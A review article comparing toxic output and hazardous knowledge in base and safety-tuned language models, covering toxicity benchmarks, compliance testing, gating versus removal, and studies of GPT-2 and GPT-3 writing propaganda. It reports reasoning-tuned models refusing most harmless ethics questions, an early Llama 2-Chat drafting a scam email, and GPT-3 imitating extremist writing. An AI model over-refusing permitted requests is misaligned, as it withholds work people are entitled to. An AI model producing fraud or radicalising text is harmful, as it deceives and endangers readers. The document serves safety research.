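# Harmful Output and Hazardous Knowledge in Base and Safety-Tuned Language Models

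## What base models and safety-tuned models are

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. The first stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. Later stages turn the base model into an assistant that answers requests and refuses some of them. Most released chat models are such assistants. Either version can produce abusive text, and either may contain information that would help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. The effect of later training on these risks matters in practice because developers of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone may download, run and modify) often publish the base version alongside the finished one.

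### From next-token prediction to refusal

The pieces of text are tokens: short words, or fragments of longer ones. In pretraining the network works through a very large corpus, mostly web pages, with books, academic papers and computer code mixed in. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. In symbols, training minimises

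$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. No term in the formula rewards truth or penalises harm. A threat on a forum and a paragraph from a chemistry textbook count alike, token for token.

A base model given only the question "How long should I boil an egg?" may well continue with a cooking time, since answers often follow questions on the web. It may also continue with a second question, as on an FAQ page, or with a food blogger's memories of breakfast. If the user first supplies the opening of a cookery column in which each question is followed by its answer, a cooking time becomes by far the most likely continuation. The base model has the information in both cases, but it does not reliably provide it when given the question alone.

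Instruction tuning gives a model the habit of answering requests. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good answer, and train the model further on the pairs. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes each pair as $(x_i, y_i)$, an instruction and a satisfactory response. After this training, the model reliably answers the egg question with a cooking time. The habit can also interfere with other tasks. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts to continue. The base models continued them, but the instruction-tuned models tended to treat the passage as a problem to solve, summarising it, rating it or answering questions in it, until the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue.

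Safety tuning can use the same kind of pairs, matching a harmful request with a refusal or a softened answer. It can also use preference data, which consist of triples $(x_i, y_i^+, y_i^-)$ containing a request, a better response and a worse one. Training then makes the better response more probable relative to the worse. For the egg question, the better response might give times for both soft and hard eggs; for a harmful request, it would be the refusal. Some developers train directly on these comparisons. Others first train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, then adjust the language model until its responses score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Gemma 2*, used this second method with a reward model about ten times the size of the model being trained, and chose its training recipe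 to improve helpfulness and reduce harm together. Instruction tuning and safety tuning therefore use the same methods, often in a single training run.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A claim that one model is "more harmful" than another can refer to any of four things.

The most visible kind of harmful output is toxic text, meaning text that readers would find rude, hateful or threatening. Researchers usually measure it with a toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that readers would find a passage toxic. A model can produce toxic text even when the prompt is harmless.

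A model's willingness to answer harmful requests is a separate matter, usually measured by its compliance rate. This is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives an on-topic answer that attempts the task, even if the answer is wrong.

Hazardous knowledge is information stored in a model's weights that could help someone cause serious harm, especially with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A common test for it is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on knowledge close to the hazardous parts of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Random guessing would get about 25% of them right.

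Finally, the usefulness, or actionability, of a harmful answer is the extent to which it is correct, specific and complete enough to act on. A model may pick the right answer to a four-option multiple-choice question and still be unable to write a procedure that works.

Suppose a tester puts the same request, for help with a dangerous pathogen, to three imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | Toxic text | Willingness | Hazardous knowledge | Usefulness of its answer |
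|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chat model, trained on angry forum posts, with no refusal training | High | High | Low | Low: confident nonsense |
| Large base model, trained mainly on scientific papers | Low | Unsteady: often continues with something other than an answer | High | Sometimes high |
| Large safety-tuned model | Low | Low: it refuses | Not visible from the refusal | None, as long as it refuses |

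A compliance test ranks the small chat model as the worst of the three, although its answers would be of little use to anyone. A knowledge test ranks it as the safest. The large base model would look fairly harmless on the compliance test, but only because its output drifted into a list of references.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) draws part of this distinction by separating harmful capability, a model's capacity to increase a user's ability to do harm, from refusal. The paper argues that a model without dangerous capabilities may still be acceptable to deploy if it refuses weakly, while a model with dangerous capabilities calls for restricted access even if it refuses strongly. Its definition of capability covers both knowledge and usefulness. This is convenient for policy but too coarse for comparing a base model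 with its tuned version, since instruction tuning could make answers more usable without adding knowledge.

### Base models and helpful-only models

A helpful-only model follows instructions but has no working refusal training. People sometimes call it "the model before safety training", which causes confusion because the phrase fits a base model equally well. Of the two, only the helpful-only model has had instruction tuning. It will tell a user how long to cook an egg as dependably as a commercial chatbot, and it will also try to fulfill harmful requests.

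Because a helpful-only model answers dependably, testers who want to know the worst a model could do often prefer it to the base model. When a base model fails to produce a dangerous answer, the tester cannot easily tell whether it lacked the information or its text went off topic. With a helpful-only model, the tester can mostly rule out the second explanation, as well as the possibility that a refusal is hiding the answer. Bowen and colleagues define a "pre-mitigation model" as one that refuses no queries and is at least as capable as the released version on topics where refusals do not arise. Despite the name, it need not be an earlier version. Developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at once, so there may be no saved copy of the weights (a checkpoint) for a model that is helpful but does not refuse. The company then has to make a helpful-only model specially for the tests.

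A survey in early 2025 found that developers were inconsistent in how they tested models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had published detailed comparisons of its o1 model with and without mitigations. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without defining how often it refused, and Meta ran cybersecurity tests "without guardrails" on models that still refused. Any refusals that remain during testing lower the measured capability.

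Another reason to treat such results as minimum estimates is that stronger elicitation might reveal more capability. Elicitation means any way of getting a model to show what it can do, from rewording a prompt to additional training. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), a blog post, reports that small base models refuse some harmful requests. In the comments, one reader argued that even testing a true helpful-only model falls short of a full-strength test, because a determined attacker could train it further toward a particular goal. Another replied that getting past refusals does not require further training, though training does help bring out stronger capabilities. Neither commenter assumed that a low score under weak elicitation proves that a model lacks the capability.

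### Why "base" is no longer a clean category

Strictly defined, a base model has learned only to predict text. For older models, people wrote most of that text. Milička and colleagues chose OpenAI's davinci-002 as the most important base model in their study because it was the last available member of its family without reinforcement learning. They compare it to steel made before the first atomic tests, which scientists value because it is free of fallout. They call davinci-002 only "relatively" clean, but for newer base models such as Llama and Mistral, they could not rule out training on the output of other language models.

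Some of that contamination is accidental. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users posted its answers online, and later web crawls collected them, including refusals. Kissane and colleagues noticed that two later base models often refused in a chatbot's phrasing, whereas LLaMA 1, trained on earlier text, gave short, blunt responses. They caution that LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model.

Developers also deliberately add instruction data and model-written text to pretraining. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes mixing in instruction data. Yang and colleagues did the same for Qwen2 to improve instruction following, and they used earlier Qwen models to filter out poor text and write new pretraining text. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes using instruction-tuned models to help write and evaluate pretraining data, so even the "base" Qwen2.5 models were trained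 partly on text that chat models wrote or selected.

Google's Gemma 2 departs from the definition in another way, because safety work began before there was a base model to tune. Its developers kept the filters of the first *Gemma* (2024), which used hand-written rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content from the pretraining corpus and so reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". *Gemma 2* also describes training the two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model assigned to each possible next token instead of learning from the actual next token.

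These are 2024 models, and the practice has since become more deliberate. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually open account of how the Allen Institute for AI trained a base model. Olmo 3 Base is the result of up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, and a shorter stage on long documents. The team included instruction data in midtraining, some of it from the tuning set of an earlier chat model, along with "thinking traces", which are step-by-step reasoning written by other models. In a test on an intermediate version of the mix, including the instruction data and traces raised the average score on the team's base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7, and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Given such gains, few developers have a reason to leave this kind of data out of their base models.

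The same team found that the contamination can be hard to detect from outside. When they kept the markers that separate speakers in a chat in the training data, the base model began to output them, and its score on a school mathematics test fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. They replaced the markers with blank lines, so a base model that shows no sign of chat formatting may still have been trained on chats.

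Other recent reports also describe instruction-style data in pretraining. *K2-V2* (2025), on an open model from the LLM360 project, reports that the pretraining corpus includes roughly 950 billion words of question-and-answer text generated by a small chat model, in a stage where the developers say they were being conservative. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, which announces a 400-billion-parameter model, states, "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in." To address this, the company published an extra checkpoint. According to its model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the checkpoint stops at 10 trillion of the full 17 trillion training tokens and contains no instruction data.

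Even TrueBase is probably not as free of synthetic text as davinci-002. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that the data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, partly by rewriting web pages as questions and answers. The data mix contained 20 trillion tokens in three phases, with only 7 trillion in the last two phases combined. If all the synthetic text went into the mix, more than a trillion tokens of it must have been in the first phase, which is where TrueBase comes from.

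Researchers also disagree on where the base stage ends. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, counts midtraining as the last part of pretraining, done on unlabelled text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and treats midtraining as a separate phase that often includes instruction-formatted data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses the term for further training of a finished base model, which for recent coding models involves hundreds of billions of tokens of long, tool-using work sessions. Olmo 3 Base would count as a base model under one of these usages and as a later-stage model under another.

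Comparing a base model with its safety-tuned version measures only what the later training stages added. If filters had already removed some abusive text from the pretraining data, the base model starts out milder, and safety tuning appears to do less than it would for a model trained on raw web text. Instruction data in pretraining can have the opposite effect, since a base model that has learned to answer questions may answer harmful ones too. The comparison is impossible for some models. Ettinger and colleagues point out, for example, that Alibaba has released no base version of Qwen 3 32B.

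### Gating and removal

When a safety-tuned model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, its training may have blocked it from expressing information that is still in its weights (gating), or the information may no longer be there (removal). Developers can also aim for removal from the start by leaving hazardous documents out of the pretraining data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does.

Safety tuning makes a model more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. It could do this by removing the hazardous information or by leaving it in place and changing how the model responds, and a refusal doesn't show which happened. Distinguishing the two requires elicitation, which means trying to draw the information out of the model. Recovering a hazardous fact with light elicitation shows that the model still had it, but failing to recover it doesn't show that the fact is gone, because the tester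 may have used a poor method. Tuning could also remove some details and only block the model from giving others.

Safety tuning might remove hazardous knowledge from a model or only block access to it. If it only blocks access, a base model and its safety-tuned version hold much the same knowledge, and publishing the weights of either one releases that knowledge. If it removes the knowledge, the base weights are more dangerous to publish.

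## Toxic text before and after tuning

Researchers began measuring toxic text before compliance, hazardous knowledge or actionability, and they have compared the toxicity of base and tuned models since 2022. Nearly all of this work uses a version of the same procedure, and most of it relies on the same classifier.

### How the standard test works

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) developed the procedure on five early language models in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective, a Google service that rates the toxicity of text. A random sample would have contained few toxic sentences, so they kept 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They split each sentence in half and used the first half, about a dozen tokens long, as the prompt. Perspective scored about 22,000 of these prompts as toxic and about 77,000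 as non-toxic.

A model receives one opening at a time and continues it for up to 20 tokens. It picks each token partly at random, favoring likelier ones, so the same opening can produce different continuations. The researchers collected 25 continuations per opening and scored each one with Perspective. Perspective's developers define toxic text as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. They trained the service on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and calibrated its scores to work as probabilities.

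Two numbers summarise the results. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, with $N$ prompts and $k$ continuations of each. The expected maximum toxicity is the worst score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \le k} s_{ij}.$$

The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the $k$ continuations scores 0.5 or more:

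$$\text{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j \le k} s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right].$$

Both numbers go up when the tester draws more samples, even though the model stays the same. For example, if a hypothetical model's continuations of a single prompt score 0.1 nine times out of ten and 0.8 otherwise, the average score is 0.17. The chance that all $k$ continuations score 0.1 is $0.9^k$, so the expected maximum is $0.8 - 0.7 \times 0.9^k$.

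| Continuations drawn | Average score | Expected maximum toxicity | Chance of at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 41% |
| 25 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 93% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.80 | almost 100% |

Real models behave the same way. With no prompt, OpenAI's GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100.

A toxicity probability can also make a model seem more toxic than it is. If every prompt carried the same risk, a model that wrote something toxic in only 2.7% of its continuations would have a toxicity probability of about 50% over 25 attempts. Figures from different papers often can't be compared directly, either. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) drew three continuations per prompt, with reduced randomness, for a "challenging" subset of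 about 1,200 prompts. A larger version of GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 64% of them. Gehman and colleagues had reported 88% for the small version on toxic prompts. The two figures come from different prompts and different numbers of attempts, so they aren't evidence that the larger model is less toxic.

### From GPT-2 to Llama 2

In the 2020 tests, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic openings and 88% on toxic ones. GPT-3, more than a thousand times larger, had about the same results, at 50% and 87%. Some of the non-toxic openings that led every model to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". Insults fairly commonly follow these on the web, so a base model's training rewards it for continuing such openings with abuse.

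Gehman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Blocking a list of swearwords lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic openings only from 48% to 43%. Further pretraining on non-toxic web documents lowered it to 23%, and from 88% to 59% on toxic openings. This pretraining was neither instruction tuning nor safety tuning, but it already raised the question of whether later training can make a model forget toxic text it has learned. The researchers suspected that some of it might be hard to unlearn.

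OpenAI's comparison two years later gave an early and rather awkward answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT by training it on human-written answers and then on human preferences. They tested both models on 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, spread roughly evenly over the toxicity scale, and reported the average Perspective score. Each opening came with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, or with an instruction to be biased. These are the averages for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters:

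| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, GPT-3 and InstructGPT produced about equally toxic text. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT became less toxic, while GPT-3 barely changed. Human raters, who judged responses to 1,729 of the prompts, saw the same pattern in these two conditions. When asked to be biased, InstructGPT wrote considerably more toxic text than GPT-3, and the gap was wider at 6 billion parameters (0.512 for InstructGPT against 0.261 for GPT-3).

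The training explains much of this. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when a user asked for something potentially harmful, so InstructGPT got a good deal of instruction tuning but little safety tuning, and it learned to follow harmful instructions too. The result also bears on whether tuning gates an ability or removes it. InstructGPT has not lost the ability to write abuse, since it produces more on request than its base model does.

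*Llama 2* (2023) reports a much larger drop. Meta prompted the models with text from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written sentences about demographic groups in which the hostility is mostly implied rather than expressed in slurs. A classifier judged between 21.19% and 26.10% of outputs toxic for the four pretrained models, and at most 0.02% for the four chat models. Meta had tuned the chat models specifically for safety, training them on safe answers to adversarial prompts and building a separate safety reward model.

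Other developers' tuned models improved far less on the same test. The 7-billion-parameter Falcon fell from 14.53% to 7.89% in its instruction-tuned version, and MPT of the same size fell from 22.32% to 16.33%. Tuning reduced toxicity in all three families in 2023, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on what each developer had trained for.

The measured effect of tuning also depends on the prompts. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) covers the same pair of 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models whose rate of toxic output fell from 21.25% to 0.00% in Meta's test. Here the share of outputs scoring above 0.5 fell only from 9.2% to 6.3%, and on three of the six prompt sets the chat model's rate was higher than the base model's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the overall share fell from 7.8% to 4.1%. Meta's 0.00% applies to one kind of prompt, as judged by one classifier,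 and doesn't establish a general property of Llama 2-Chat.

### Results from 2026

A more recent comparison separates toxic from non-toxic prompts, a distinction that matters a lot. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave seven models prompts of both kinds from the DecodingTrust benchmark and scored the outputs with Perspective. The study included instruction-tuned counterparts for two of the base models. The figures are toxicity probabilities.

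| Model | Toxic prompts, base | Toxic prompts, tuned | Non-toxic prompts, base | Non-toxic prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 62.79% | 20.33% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 79.26% | 21.67% | 4.67% |

Tuning removed 87% of Llama's toxic results and 78% of Mistral's on non-toxic prompts, but only 36% and 20% on toxic prompts. The tuned models rarely respond to an ordinary sentence with abuse, but they still continue abusive prompts with more abuse most of the time. The researchers also read a sample of the toxic outputs and found that they usually continued the type of toxicity in the prompt, such as insults or sexual language.

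Google filtered Gemma 7B's pretraining data, but the model's toxicity probabilities (98.41% on toxic prompts and 20.92% on non-toxic ones) were nearly the same as those of the Llama and Mistral base models. This doesn't settle whether filtering helps, because in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Gemma models produced less toxic text than the two Llama models both before and after tuning.

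The 2026 table calls for caution, partly because its models are small and old by current standards. They have 7 or 8 billion parameters and came out in 2023 and 2024. The paper's definition of toxicity probability, the average toxicity score as a percentage, also can't be right. Llama 3.1 8B has a toxicity probability of 98.75% on toxic prompts but an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84, and an average can't be higher than the maximum. The figures look much more like shares of prompts, because all seven values for non-toxic prompts match a whole number of prompts out of 1,200. If so, they probably follow the definition that Gehman and colleagues used. The paper also does not give the number of continuations per prompt, so readers can't work out how often a single continuation was toxic. These problems make the absolute levels harder to interpret, but the comparison between base and tuned models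 still holds if the researchers treated both in the same way.

Other evidence confirms that a good deal of toxicity remains after tuning. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) gave ToxiGen prompts to four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and between 33.7% and 39.5% of the outputs scored above 0.5 on Perspective. Meta reported near-zero rates on the same dataset, but it used different models and a different classifier, and the researchers describe their version as a stress test. Results also varied within the paper, where Llama 3.2 3B scored 33.7% in one test and 26.8% in another.

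In the same study, models sorted ToxiGen sentences into toxic and harmless ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless sentences as toxic, while the instruction-tuned version flagged 1% and missed none of the toxic ones. Some of the base model's errors may come from its difficulty with following the question at all. Although the tuned model could recognise toxic text almost perfectly when asked, 39.5% of its own outputs were toxic. Further training on pairs of toxic sentences and cleaned-up rewrites cut that rate to 20.0%.

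Later training can also undo some of what safety tuning achieved. Developers now often train an instruction-tuned model further so that it reasons step by step before it answers. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared such reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, using 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. It scored only the final answers, not the reasoning. The results below are on the paper's expected-toxicity measure, averaged over the models in each group.

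| Kind of model | Neutral instructions | Instructions that forbid toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 17.72% | 13.46% |
| After training on written-out reasoning | 41.93% | 40.89% |
| After reinforcement learning for reasoning | 31.37% | 20.89% |

Training on written-out reasoning more than doubled the toxicity of the models' output, and telling these models to avoid toxic text had almost no effect. Reinforcement learning increased toxicity less, and the models trained that way still responded to the instruction. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Training on reasoning examples seems to have weakened this ability to reduce toxicity through instructions.

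The study's other tests suggest that the reasoning models had become worse at telling when to refuse, rather than simply ceasing to refuse. The models trained on written-out reasoning refused 82.73% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.52% before. Kini and colleagues found that larger shifts away from the original model's output probabilities often went together with larger losses of this sort, which fits the idea that training aimed purely at reasoning lets other behaviour drift. This doesn't show that reasoning itself causes toxicity, and a developer who included safety examples in the reasoning training might well get a different result.

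It is hard to say how far any of this applies to the largest current models. In their survey of technical reports, Kini and colleagues list no toxicity evaluation for Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3. Developers still test for refusals, but most public results on toxic text come from small open-weight models.

### What a toxicity score misses

Perspective makes systematic mistakes. Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that toxicity classifiers rely too much on particular words. They overrate the toxicity of text in African American English and of text that mentions a minority identity, such as a man's plain statement that he is gay. They also miss hostility that uses no offensive words. Both errors can distort a comparison between a base model and its tuned version. A model's score may improve if tuning makes it avoid the subject of minority groups altogether, even though it has not become any more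 respectful. The score will also improve if tuning teaches the model to express prejudice in polite language.

The classifier is also less reliable on text written by models than by people. In a small check, three RealToxicityPrompts researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the outputs. Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88% to support the usual threshold of 0.5, though the 80% is the relevant figure for their experiments. An error rate of that size matters little when a toxicity rate falls from 20% to 3%, but it matters more when the difference is two or three percentage points.

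Perspective's scores also change over time. Saglam and Kalogerias, who used the service for work published in 2026, reran every older method in their comparison because it no longer gave the same text the same score as before. Perspective figures from 2020 and 2026 therefore can't reliably be compared. Comparisons within one study, with both models scored at about the same time, avoid this problem and are more reliable.

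The task itself may also affect the results. Continuing half a sentence suits a base model, but a chat model may respond to the text instead, as Milička and colleagues found with longer passages. Such a response may well be milder than a continuation, in which case part of the measured drop in toxicity comes from the change of task. Ouyang and colleagues saw signs of this. Their least toxic model, which had been trained on human-written answers but not yet on preferences, also scored lowest at continuing the prompt, and they suspected that it was producing very short or broken text.

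Sometimes a model completes the insult in a prompt and then adds that it cannot engage with that kind of language, as in one output that Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu reproduce. Perspective fairly gives such an output a high toxicity score, but the output combines behaviors from two different stages of training. A test with full requests would be closer to the way people use chat models, and InstructGPT's results with instructions suggest that it could make a tuned model look either better or worse.

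The most serious limit of toxicity scores is that they measure how rude a text is, not whether it helps someone do harm. Clear, courteous and accurate instructions for making a weapon would score lower than a foul-mouthed explanation of how to boil an egg. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) used Perspective to score models' answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Most models had fairly low scores, and open-weight and proprietary models did about equally well. The paper takes this as a sign that open models can control toxicity as well as proprietary ones. That is reasonable if toxicity means rudeness, but jailbreaks seek harmful help, which a model can give politely.

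In one example from Meta's report, an early version of Llama 2-Chat was asked to write a scam email and produced a courteous plea for money from a supposed robbery victim. A later version, with more safety tuning, refused. A classifier that looks for rudeness would give both responses low scores, even though the first could be used to defraud someone.

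## Propaganda and fake news written by GPT-2 and GPT-3

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 were base models in the strict sense, so studies of how propagandists might use them are the first sizeable body of evidence on the misuse of base models. Several of these studies tested whether readers believed a text or changed their minds after reading it, which a toxicity score cannot measure.

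### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and used the time between releases to study the risks with outside partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes this process and includes the partners' research. Two of the partners, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, surveyed readers on how credible they found news stories written by GPT-2.

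| Parameters | Release in 2019 | Stories picked by people: share rated credible | Unpicked stories: average credibility, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | not tested | not tested |
| 355 million | May | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | about 75% | 6.91 |

The two columns of ratings come from different experiments. In the first, each model wrote 20 continuations of a *New York Times* article, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the best continuations from the two larger models about as credible as real *Times* articles. In the second, each model wrote 300 stories, and a program removed advertisements and similar stray text without any human selection. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Both experiments used GPT-2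 without retraining it.

The stories that were not hand-picked were often poor. Many readers could not follow a logical thread, and one complained that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars. No reader suggested that a machine had written the text, though the open question was about credibility, not authorship. Kreps and McCain also noticed that readers who spotted a mistake or a missing source often called the story credible anyway because it sounded plausible. This helps explain why the largest model gained so little in credibility over the next largest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Larger models improved more in accuracy than in believability, which mattered more to readers.

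OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no direct misuse. These people showed little technical understanding, and most of the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues caution that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. By the time of the final release, outsiders had replicated GPT-2 and one group had published a similar model, so withholding the weights would have protected less than it had in February. Staged release set off a debate, and some people still recommended it several years later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The monitoring can't show whether the delay helped, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published all four models at once.

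### Extremist versions of GPT-2

Another partner, the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute, collected right-wing extremist, Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writing and trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection. The copies remained base models, like the milder GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues later made in the same way.

The Middlebury team tested whether the four copies' outputs stayed consistent with their ideologies. They compared the vocabulary of the outputs with that of the source texts and used a program to sort the outputs by topic. Each copy quickly picked up the specialised vocabulary of its sources. The topics mostly matched the ideologies, although one analysis did not clearly distinguish right-wing extremism. The right-wing copy's outputs sometimes strayed from its ideology. One attacked imperialism and Christianity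 for several lines before returning to the usual hostility to Islam, apparently because one of the source manifestos lists opposing arguments to rebut them.

These measures assess only consistency, and consistent text may not persuade anyone. The 2019 report describes a planned survey in which experts and ordinary readers would try to tell the outputs from real extremist writing, but it contains no results. In the report's small test of automatic detection, retraining GPT-2 made its text much harder to recognise. However, the detector rarely mistook human writing for machine writing, so even a few positive results from one account or network would be good grounds for suspicion.

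### Grover's propaganda

The detector in that test came from *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, in which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built a model called Grover to learn what a propagandist could do with a language model before anyone tried it on a large scale. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and the same architecture as GPT-2, but it was trained only on news, 120 gigabytes of articles. Each article came with its headline, date, authors and web domain, so a user could steer Grover by filling in these details, without retraining it.

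The researchers collected 100 news articles from reputable sites and 100 articles from known propaganda sites. Grover wrote its own version of each from the headline and publication details. Three paid raters then judged every article, including on whether it read as if it came from a trustworthy source. On a scale from 1 to 3, the human-written propaganda scored 2.19 and Grover's scored 2.42. Grover's ordinary news did not match the quality of the journalists' work.

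Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that the question about trustworthiness emphasises style. A model trained on thousands of established news sites would probably write propaganda in the tone of a news report, which some of the human-written originals may have lacked. Grover's propaganda was also less consistent with the headline, date and author it was given, with raters scoring it 2.64 out of 3 on this measure, against 2.85 for the originals. A propagandist using Grover might therefore have got an article that seemed more respectable but made the intended point slightly less exactly.

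The Grover project argued that the model should be published because it was also the best detector of its own writing. Grover distinguished its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, while the next best detector reached 73%. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing such models has benefits for defence, but objected that it also enables misuse and that detectors can be evaded.

### GPT-3 and the end of retraining

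GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was more than a hundred times the size of the largest GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and let selected users send text to the model over the internet. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, repeated the Middlebury work on GPT-3 and found it far easier. Retraining GPT-2 had taken them 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, and its output always sounded like a manifesto. Without retraining, GPT-3 could imitate several kinds of extremist writing from short prompts, including forum discussions. It could also do this in Russian, though with more grammatical mistakes than in English.

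The published examples involved little human selection, since they came from the first or second attempt at each prompt. The study's evidence about readers is weaker. McGuffie and Newhouse listed four features of text that contributes to radicalisation, including a strong group identity and the appearance of a large, active movement, and judged for themselves that GPT-3 could produce such text. Their conclusion that the model could help radicalise people is therefore informed opinion about the texts. They did not measure the effect on readers, but recommended a reader survey as a next step.

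McGuffie and Newhouse found that GPT-3 answered plain factual questions about extremist groups in a neutral tone and, in their judgement, mostly correctly. When the prompt included slanted text, the same model gave conspiratorial answers to the same questions, so its neutral answers were no safeguard. They considered OpenAI's precautions strong, but these applied to the service and were not built into the model. They were more concerned about copycat models that anyone could run without such precautions.

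The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, tested GPT-3 on a broader range of tasks in 2021. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* treats the model as part of a team with a person who writes the prompts and edits the results.

| Task | How GPT-3 did, and with what help |
|---|---|
| Short messages on a set theme | Excelled with little human involvement |
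| A longer story that fits a given worldview | Did well, and more consistently after retraining |
| News articles rewritten from a new angle | Did reasonably well with little human help, in a small test |
| New conspiracy narratives | Imitated the style easily; the effect on followers is unclear |
| Messages aimed at particular groups | A person and GPT-3 together wrote credible ones in minutes |
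| Messages meant to change opinions | A person and GPT-3 together changed some survey answers |

After people read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected, the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled. This was a change in survey answers, and it was partly due to the human selection of the messages.

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), a follow-up to the Cornell surveys of GPT-2, had earlier found almost no such effect. Its experiments again used news stories generated from a prompt. Readers largely failed to tell the model's stories from human ones, and their party loyalties influenced how credible they found them, but reading the stories hardly changed their views on foreign policy. CSET's stronger result may be due to the purpose of its texts as well as to GPT-3's larger size. CSET's messages were meant to persuade and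 had passed a human editor, whereas a news story about a foreign policy event can be believable without arguing for anything.

The closest comparison with real propaganda is a preregistered 2024 survey experiment. It measured how much US respondents agreed with the main claims of articles by foreign propagandists and of articles by davinci, the base version of GPT-3, which the researchers prompted but did not retrain. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive even without human help. They were more persuasive when a fluent English speaker edited the prompt, discarded weak outputs or did both, and under some conditions they were as persuasive as the original propaganda.

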